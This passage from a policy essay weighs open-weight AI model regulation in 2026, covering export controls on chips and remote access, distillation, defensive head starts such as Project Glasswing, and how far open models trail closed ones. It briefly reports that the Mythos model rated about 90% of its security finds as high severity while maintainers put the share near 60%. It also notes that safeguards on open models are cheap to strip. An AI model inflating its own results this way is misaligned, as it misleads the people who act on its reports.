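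The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, but it was evading controls on hardware, not on weights. Gomes also cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models, which happened while open weights were freely available, so a restriction can't have caused it. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This evidence is more relevant because it involves people ignoring a ban, but the ban is an employer's and the tools are still easy to access.

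The June shutdown is a more direct case because a government restricted access to two models. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, perhaps because investors expected customers to switch, but the rise doesn't show how many did. Zhipu must have built the model before the order, so the order didn't create this alternative, though it may have helped Zhipu attract customers.

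Gomes has better evidence that many countries depend on others for AI computing. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the GPUs needed for AI. The United States and China have 49 of these GPU regions, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. A country without GPU clusters can't train its own frontier model, but it can download a smaller open one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Tse and colleagues give the example of languages that large developers neglect.

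However, Amodei would exempt most of those smaller models from testing. The dependence argument is strong against a general ban on open weights but much weaker against testing a few frontier models, which poorer countries would struggle to run anyway. A country that downloads an open model also still depends on foreign chips to run it and on a foreign company to make the next one.

Gomes also argues that model weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges. Export controls work reasonably well on physical equipment that inspectors can trace. Attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code. Weights are also files, so controls imposed after publication would probably fail for the same reason.

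Once published, model weights spread like encryption software, but they are harder to produce. A few programmers could write an encryption program, while training a frontier model, more like enriching uranium, takes a large amount of specialised equipment that few organisations have. Gomes draws a similar conclusion and proposes building controls into chips. Gomes also accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities.

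### Whether broad access favours defenders

In his post for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with much of the letter, accepting that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. But he doubts that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow biological defence can be.

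Nvidia came closest to answering on the same day, when it launched an alliance of companies to build open security tools. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that the risks of misuse are "not unique to open systems" and that keeping weights closed won't stop a determined attacker. It adds that defenders need models they can run themselves, and points to Hugging Face, which used an open model to investigate a break-in after closed models had refused to help. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in April 2026 by the AI newsletter Interconnects, had made the related argument that a broad restriction could leave defenders less prepared for cyberattacks. Interconnects also signed the letter.

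This argument addresses Amodei's concern about cybersecurity but not about biology. A company that finds a flaw in its own software with an open model can often fix it quickly, but a hospital can't use the same model to vaccinate a country. Defenders may gain more than attackers in cybersecurity and much less in biology, so a general claim about "broad access" is probably wrong whichever side makes it.

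Even in cybersecurity, defenders' need for good models doesn't establish that everyone should have the weights. Anthropic gives vetted organisations early use of its cyber models through Project Glasswing. This helps the chosen defenders without giving attackers the weights, but a small firm or a foreign hospital may never be chosen.

### What would test the claims

Most of these disagreements are about facts, and researchers could test them:

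| Claim | A useful test |
|---|---|
| Open weights increase competition | Compare prices for a given level of performance before and after a major open release |
| Open models add little risk | Give matched groups web search, a closed model with its safeguards, an older open model or a new one with its safeguards removed, and compare how well they do at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task |
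| Broad access helps defenders more | After an open release, compare how fast attackers exploit new flaws with how fast organisations install the fixes |
| Outside review makes models safer | Count the serious faults that outsiders find, then measure how many users still run the faulty version six months after a fix |
| Restriction displaces use | Use records from hosting companies to see where customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went in June 2026, and how many came back |

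Some of this data would be hard to get. Hosting companies treat their customer records as confidential, and nobody can count the copies of a model that people run privately.

Other parts of the case depend on values. Kapoor and colleagues see a benefit in itself in letting people outside a few companies decide what a model should and shouldn't do, and Gomes similarly values national independence. After seeing Washington's order take Anthropic's models offline worldwide, a foreign government might accept some extra risk of misuse to have a model that nobody else can switch off.

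## The case for building defences before open models catch up

Even if every American developer tested its models and withheld the dangerous ones, someone elsewhere would probably publish an equivalent before long. Several researchers conclude that governments can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't prevent it, and should use the delay to prepare.

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what a coming model will let attackers do, and ends when attackers can get such a model. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep such models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

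Toner thinks this could work for policies aimed at the frontier, because training the best model keeps getting more expensive and few organisations can afford it. But misuse depends on a fixed level of capability. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid is just as dangerous after better models overtake it, and by then it is much cheaper to build. She compares this to a world where making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

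### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the theory behind this. A developer's money buys a certain amount of computation, and its algorithms turn that computation into a model with a certain performance:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computation, f_a converts computation into performance, and p is the result. Chips get cheaper for the work they do, which improves f_h, and researchers find better training methods, which improves f_a. This has two effects:

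- **The access effect:** a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys higher performance, so the leaders can go further.

Suppose the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls threefold a year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million in four years. A firm with $10 million could build it after about two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after more than eight. A leading developer that still spends $100 million four years from now would get a model that would cost $8.1 billion today.

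Pilz and colleagues infer that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and will still have better models when others reach the same capabilities. They could use those models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But this advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves them. If hacking has a similar ceiling, the leaders might still be able to run more copies of a model than attackers can, but each copy would be no more capable than an attacker's.

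The basic version of the theory assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. As Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, that no longer holds once a firm publishes its model's weights, so the hobbyist may not have to wait eight years. Falling costs still matter, because they increase the number of firms that could publish such weights.

### How fast the cost falls

Past examples roughly fit the threefold rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price.

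Most recent estimates cover only the fall in computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and leave out cheaper chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a fall of roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less computation. It finds falls of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable.

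MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of the headline estimates. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, tracks the least computation any model has used to reach each level of capability. Distillation may account for some of the fall in that minimum. If so, the resulting models would be no less dangerous, but followers would need a leader to copy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, uses a range of three- to sixtyfold.

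The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to a $100 million training run:

| Yearly fall | Estimate | Time until it costs $1 million | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years | $6.3 million |
| 3× | Low end in *The Closing Window* | 4.2 years | $1.2 million |
| 6× | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years | $77,000 |
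| 10× | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 years | $10,000 |
| 60× | MIRI | 1.1 years | $8 |

These figures hold chip prices constant. If chips also give twice as much computation per dollar every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for 2006 to 2021, the $1.2 million falls to about $300,000. Even if the sixtyfold rate is right for now, it can't sensibly be extended over four years, because that would put the cost of training a frontier model at $8.

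Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. If that pattern continues, a hobbyist would wait longer than in the worked example, unless someone publishes the weights first.

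### What preparation involves

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, separate measures that change which models exist, or who can get them, from measures that reduce the harm once people have them. They call the second kind adaptation, and divide it by the point at which it acts. Take criminals who use a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal secret documents:

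- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could hide its staff's contact details, and the state could threaten punishment.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff, flag suspicious emails and let very few people open the documents.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones.

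None of these measures depends on which model the criminals used. Society has to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that this can be slow. Measures to reduce smoking, for example, took decades even after its dangers were widely understood.

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that relying on restriction is brittle because one leak can defeat it, while defences spread across hospitals, laboratories and software companies don't all fail together. Kapoor, who led the 2024 work on marginal risk, is also a fellow at Mozilla, which favours open models.

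Biology shows what spreading out the defences might mean. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes a strategy against a pandemic-scale attack with four parts:

1. **Managed access to information.** Developers strengthen their models' safeguards and give the most powerful tools and data to scientists with a legitimate need.
2. **Control of materials.** Companies that make DNA and RNA to order screen the requests, so that an attacker can't simply buy the parts of a pathogen.
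3. **Early detection.** Real-time monitoring picks up misuse before it goes far.
4. **Response and attribution.** Governments respond quickly and establish who was responsible, which may deter others from trying.

According to Guerra, safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but wouldn't slow a sophisticated state programme, while early detection and attribution might deter the state. Open weights weaken the safeguards most, since her team found that removing them was easy and cheap. Open weights also weaken monitoring that relies on reading people's conversations with a model, but not monitoring of laboratory orders or disease outbreaks.

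An open release weakens defences against lone attackers more than defences against states. A lone attacker may not care about being identified afterwards, so the main remaining obstacles are control of materials and the practical difficulty of laboratory work. Screening DNA orders therefore becomes more important as open models improve, and it has to cover nearly all suppliers because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen.

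### Giving defenders the first turn

A developer can also give defenders a capable closed model before releasing it more widely. The largest example from 2026 is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and later added others in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also gains, because the project introduces large customers to its most expensive model.

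Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla reported that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. In May, Anthropic said that its first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But by September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, only 10% of the flaws had been disclosed and less than 1% fixed. (Mozilla's 271 would be almost 3% of 10,000, so Garrity was presumably counting a different or larger set.) He also noted that Mythos rated about 90% of its finds as high severity, while the software's maintainers put the share closer to 60%.

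People had to confirm and repair each flaw, which was the slow part. Mozilla has paid engineers, controls its own code and can send an update to its users. Many other programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't work faster just because a model finds more flaws. An open model could later find any flaw left unrepaired.

The head start was also imperfect. A few unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos on the day it was announced. In a separate test, all eight open models tried could identify one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, so defenders may have had no head start on that flaw. However, the testers already knew there was a flaw to find, which makes the job much easier than searching a whole operating system.

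In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call efforts like Glasswing "important but insufficient". They want the same help extended to schools, hospitals, small businesses and local government, which often have nobody to act on a report of a flaw.

### Whether the lag is long enough

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models in cybersecurity by four to seven months. That was enough time for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but not for most of the software in Garrity's count. A hospital could easily take longer than that just to approve a budget.

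If a defence takes D months to put in place and open models lag by L months, attackers have an open model for D − L months before defenders are ready. With a six-month lag, a browser company that needs two months finishes early, while a hospital group that needs two years to replace its old equipment is exposed for 18 months. If a new dangerous capability appears every six months and each needs a separate two-year defence, the hospital group ends up exposed to three of them at any time, even if it starts on each defence immediately.

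This favours defences that work against many threats at once. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers are down is better protected against every kind of cyberattack, including ones nobody has predicted. Toner's suggestions for biology include stockpiles of protective equipment and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can also start on these measures before any particular model exists.

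The buffer can be longer than the lag between models because it begins when a capability is clearly forecast. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices create known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to that point. Better testing and forecasting would make the buffer begin earlier. Toner also supports limited efforts to delay open releases. In the hospital example, each extra month of lag shortens the hospital's exposure by a month, but a delay is worth much less if nobody uses it to prepare.

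The weakest part of the case is whether anyone will build these defences. In their follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the executive, but resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They think governments should get better at building resilience, and that restrictions would buy a few months at most. But even if preparing is the better policy, a government that is bad at it may not improve.

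Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence is also mixed. Defenders eventually used free tools like fuzzers to make software safer. But they acknowledge that when attacks first spread over the internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society adapted after the damage was done, which is tolerable when the damage is a website going offline for a day.

### Where defence is slower than spread

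Some harms are too large to learn from in this way. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Having the better model doesn't protect anyone in such cases, and they think governments may have to restrict the capability itself, perhaps through a moratorium on certain research. Toner accepts that the buffer could be too short and that AI-aided attacks could then cause huge damage, but she still thinks preparing will help more than restricting access.

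The two positions are closer than they look, because the access effect would continue during a moratorium. Pilz and colleagues expect a pause among developers to work only while few of them can build the dangerous model, and they doubt that even strict global oversight could fully control its spread. A restriction would still give vaccine makers and DNA suppliers more time to prepare, but governments would have to impose it before the first open release, when they have the least evidence that the danger is real.

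## The case for controlling chips and distillation, and what the controls have done

No government can recall a published model, but some may be able to influence who builds the next one. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. A developer short of chips can partly compensate by distilling a stronger model. US officials and Amodei, among others, want governments to restrict both chips and distillation. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

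### A rival's power and misuse

In his post for Anthropic, Amodei says he most fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He ranks misuse by criminals and terrorists second. Whether a model's weights are open hardly matters to the first fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

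Amodei thinks chip controls are the most direct answer to the first fear. China makes few advanced chips, and a model's power depends heavily on the computation used to train it. He claims only that the controls help indirectly against misuse, by making it harder to train models that US law can't reach.

US officials tend to treat the two aims as one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He assumes that a better model can protect people from a worse one, which Pilz and colleagues doubt for some biological threats.

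Controls can preserve the American lead without preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. If they kept Chinese developers a year behind for decades, but those developers kept publishing their weights, every dangerous capability would still become public a year after American companies reached it.

### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls and loosened them slightly in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. A seller can ship China at most half as many units of a given product as it ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register,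 2026). Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China are still banned.

Renting the chips' computing power was easier. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). By January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel had estimated in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Three gigawatts was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start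 of 2024.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) presents its new rule as a way to stop companies getting around the limits on physical shipments by renting. The rule has been in force since 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppose a supplier wants to send Nvidia servers to a data centre in Norway that rents computing power to a Chinese AI developer. The rule then works like this:

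1. **The supplier looks at the data centre's customers.** It needs a licence if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. A Norwegian subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.
2. **It adds up linked sites.** Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so splitting the servers between two connected buildings doesn't help.
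3. **It looks past intermediaries.** Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.
4. **It can't plead ignorance.** If the data centre won't explain who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use.
5. **The data centre has duties too.** If it starts renting to the Chinese developer after the servers arrive, it needs authorisation itself. Centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

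BIS decides each application on its merits, so the rule doesn't ban renting outright. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, like those that suggest products in an online shop.

The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS thinks carry a higher risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever will use them. According to National Law Review (2026), recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the parties send BIS monthly reports on the chips. Holland & Knight list a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own AI chip designs made abroad, since many chip designers now need approval before a factory can ship their most advanced chips.

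### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 because it counts more advanced Nvidia chips, each with a TPP of roughly 36,000.

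This is a lot of computing for a university but little for a frontier developer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model on which R1 is built. 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can do this in about four months. They would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a scale regulators often use to identify the largest models.

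A Chinese developer could still rent enough computing power from a single data centre to train another model like R1 without anyone needing a licence, but not enough to train a much larger one.

### Whether the rule is lawful

BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it that authority. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law.

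BIS also claims that part of the ban has applied since 2023. In its view, chips whose main remote user is a Chinese company have been "for an entity" in China since then, and suppliers that broke this requirement should report themselves. Many of these suppliers presumably thought they were following the law. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

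### Export controls on weights

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with exceptions for allies and for orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year per recipient. That allowance is more than twice the new threshold, though the allowance counted chips shipped to any buyer, while the threshold counts computing supplied to companies from the restricted countries.

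The Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* shows that the Commerce Department had both aims, naming biological weapons and hacking as well as mass surveillance. But the rule did not cover open weights, so a company that needed a licence to send a closed model to one foreign data centre could have published the same model to the whole world without one. Exempting open weights makes some sense if the worry is a rival stealing the best models, which were mostly closed, but much less if the worry is misuse.

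The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule removed its control on weights.

The government has still tried to control individual models. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was an export control directive. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations calls it the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item. It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that it doesn't become an export just because a user might obtain the model's abilities by distilling it. Giving someone a compiled program doesn't count as releasing the technology behind it just because they could laboriously extract it, and the essay applies the same reasoning to distillation.

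China may go further than the United States on open weights. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the thresholds for models include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Access through a website or hosted service would stay exempt. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well above the size threshold, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below it. Moonshot published the Kimi model's weights on 4 November, while the consultation was still open.

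Companies already have to register some transfers of these technologies, including licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If the final rules count a public download as an export, Beijing could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, which Washington can't do.

### Distillation without permission

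Amodei wants the US government to crack down on what he calls "industrial-scale distillation", which he sees as a way to partly evade the chip controls. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not put China ahead.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in February 2026. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of using distilled American models to train Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Outsiders can't check Kratsios's claim, which he made in a post on X. Both accusations also came from competitors, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and the US government competes with China.

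The best evidence would be the American company's logs, which might show hundreds of accounts with the same payment details working methodically through a list of maths problems. But only the company has these logs, and publishing them in full would expose other customers and show distillers how to avoid detection.

Resemblance between two models is weaker evidence, because a developer can pick up a rival's outputs from the web by accident, as DeepSeek says it did with R1's base model. DeepSeek's denial of deliberate copying covers only one phase of that model's training, so it doesn't address accusations about later models. But R1-Zero gained most of its mathematical skill through reinforcement learning, so distillation can't fully explain DeepSeek's progress.

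Companies can make distillation harder by verifying who their customers are, limiting how much each account can ask, looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, and showing users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. A summary deprives a distiller of the most useful training material but also makes the model's mistakes harder for honest users to spot. A determined distiller can still spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through resellers.

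The legal options are also limited. A company can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but those terms would be hard to enforce against a firm in China. The government could impose sanctions or add the firm to the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that such listings seemed certain for some Chinese companies. A listing would make a company's next model harder to build, but the models it had already published would remain available.

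Opponents reply that distillation is an ordinary technique. DeepSeek used it on its own model to make smaller ones, and the practice is common among developers. The complaint must therefore be about distilling another company's model without permission. Closed developers are in an awkward position to object, since they trained their own models on huge amounts of text without asking most of its authors. A broad ban on learning from another company's outputs could also protect the current leaders from competition.

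I find the competition argument persuasive against a broad ban.

This argument has less force against a narrow rule on fraudulent accounts, and the open letter's signatories accept that targeted legal and commercial measures should deal with distillation. The security argument is separate, because distillation spreads dangerous abilities whether or not the model's owner agreed to it.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

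Kimi K3's release in July prompted American officials to consider acting against Chinese open-weight models as well as the companies behind them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the administration weighed sanctions over the alleged distillation. According to Lawfare, other proposals would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models or make it illegal to download and deploy them. In mid-November, Singh described a ban or restriction as something Chinese developers feared and US policymakers had discussed, not as an adopted rule.

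A ban would mainly affect small and medium-sized American businesses, which use these models because they are cheap. They could switch to an American open model such as Amazon's Ergo. As Amodei argues, a ban would hardly affect criminals. Making hosts liable might reduce misuse slightly more than a ban would, because it would remove one convenient way to run a very large model, but only at hosts over which American courts have jurisdiction.

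### What the controls have achieved

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The smuggling and renting of chips are further evidence of this, because there would be little reason to go to that trouble if the chips could simply be bought. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the China analyst Paul Triolo says that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that Chinese chipmakers haven't kept up with demand.

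Yet Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Chatham House attributes this partly to more efficient algorithms and designs. But developers with more chips also benefit from efficiency, so chips still matter.

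It's hard to judge the controls by these results, because some restricted chips reached China anyway. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips. Taiwan has indicted nine people over the smuggling of servers to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips there, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the November rule after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. DePue's claim is only a post on X, and the suspicions about Megaspeed are unproven. But if even some of this is true, the latest Chinese models partly reflect access to American chips, so they are weaker evidence of what their developers could do without them.

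DeepSeek may provide a cleaner test. It plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027.

Without controls, Chinese developers would probably have had more computing power and better models by now, though nobody knows how much better. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would also have had to compete with Nvidia in China. The economist Haishi Li told Pak that the November rule will slow Chinese AI companies but leave the whole domestic market to Chinese chipmakers. If those chipmakers catch up, the controls will have left the United States with less influence later. Bessent thinks they are many years behind, while Triolo thinks supply could start to improve next year.

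A rough calculation shows what ending remote access might do. If a country loses a share s of its computing power, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, it takes this many years to make up the loss:

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)}{\ln g}$$

If s is a quarter and g is three, the delay is about three months. If g is two, it is five months. The true delay could be longer, because rented chips are often the best ones available to Chinese developers. It could be shorter if they find other suppliers or BIS grants many licences.

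For misuse, this means a dangerous open model might arrive a few months later, which would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer by the same amount. The effect on rivalry between states lasts longer, because a Chinese developer with a quarter less computing power stays at that disadvantage until it finds more chips. Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time, but argues that they can't determine who leads in AI when open releases spread innovation around the world.

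### What remains within reach after publication

Once a model's weights are public, chip controls can still affect the computing needed to serve millions of users, retrain the model on a large scale, or build its successor, but they barely hinder someone who wants to run one copy. The full-precision version of Ergo needs sixteen GPUs, about 5% of the November rule's threshold of 330 advanced chips. The rule also applies only to companies from particular countries, so a criminal group in Europe could rent sixteen GPUs without triggering it.

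## How far open models trail closed ones, and what they cost to run

The value of Toner's adaptation buffer, and of any delay that chip controls cause, depends on how long open models take to match closed ones. That time is the lag. For an open model with score O, whose weights came out on day t, the lag is

$$L = t - \min\{s : C(s) \ge O\}$$

where C(s) is the best score among the closed models available on day s. In other words, you find the first day on which a closed model did as well on the same tests, and count the days since.

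Raschka estimated the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Two careful estimates for the same model can therefore differ by a month just because people made them on different dates.

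Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models by 71 days at release, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Amazon's Ergo by 175, so these releases show no steady trend. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The lag behind the companies' internal models is therefore probably longer.

### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

On 3 December the best closed model scored 368 and the best open one 337. The 93-day lag is the time since closed models passed 337, and open models could take more or less time than that to gain the 31 points they need to reach 368. Averages of past lags are also an unreliable guide, because they leave out the gaps that still exist, and gaps last longest for the abilities that are hardest to match.

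The lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability when closed models are improving quickly. The gap is about the lag multiplied by the closed models' monthly gain, so a four-month lag means about 8 points if they gain two points a month and 16 if they gain four.

Data from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, show how this happens. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, while OpenAI's previous best model had scored 157.7. K2.6's distance from OpenAI's best model went from 6.1 points to 7.8, but its lag grew by only three days. (The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.)

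In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the same thing on another index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the closed model Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

The lag also doesn't show whether a model is good enough to be useful. R1 and Kimi K3 had fairly similar lags, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that companies pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration. But misuse, as Toner argued, also depends on a fixed level of ability, so the lag doesn't show whether a model is good enough for that either.

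### AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

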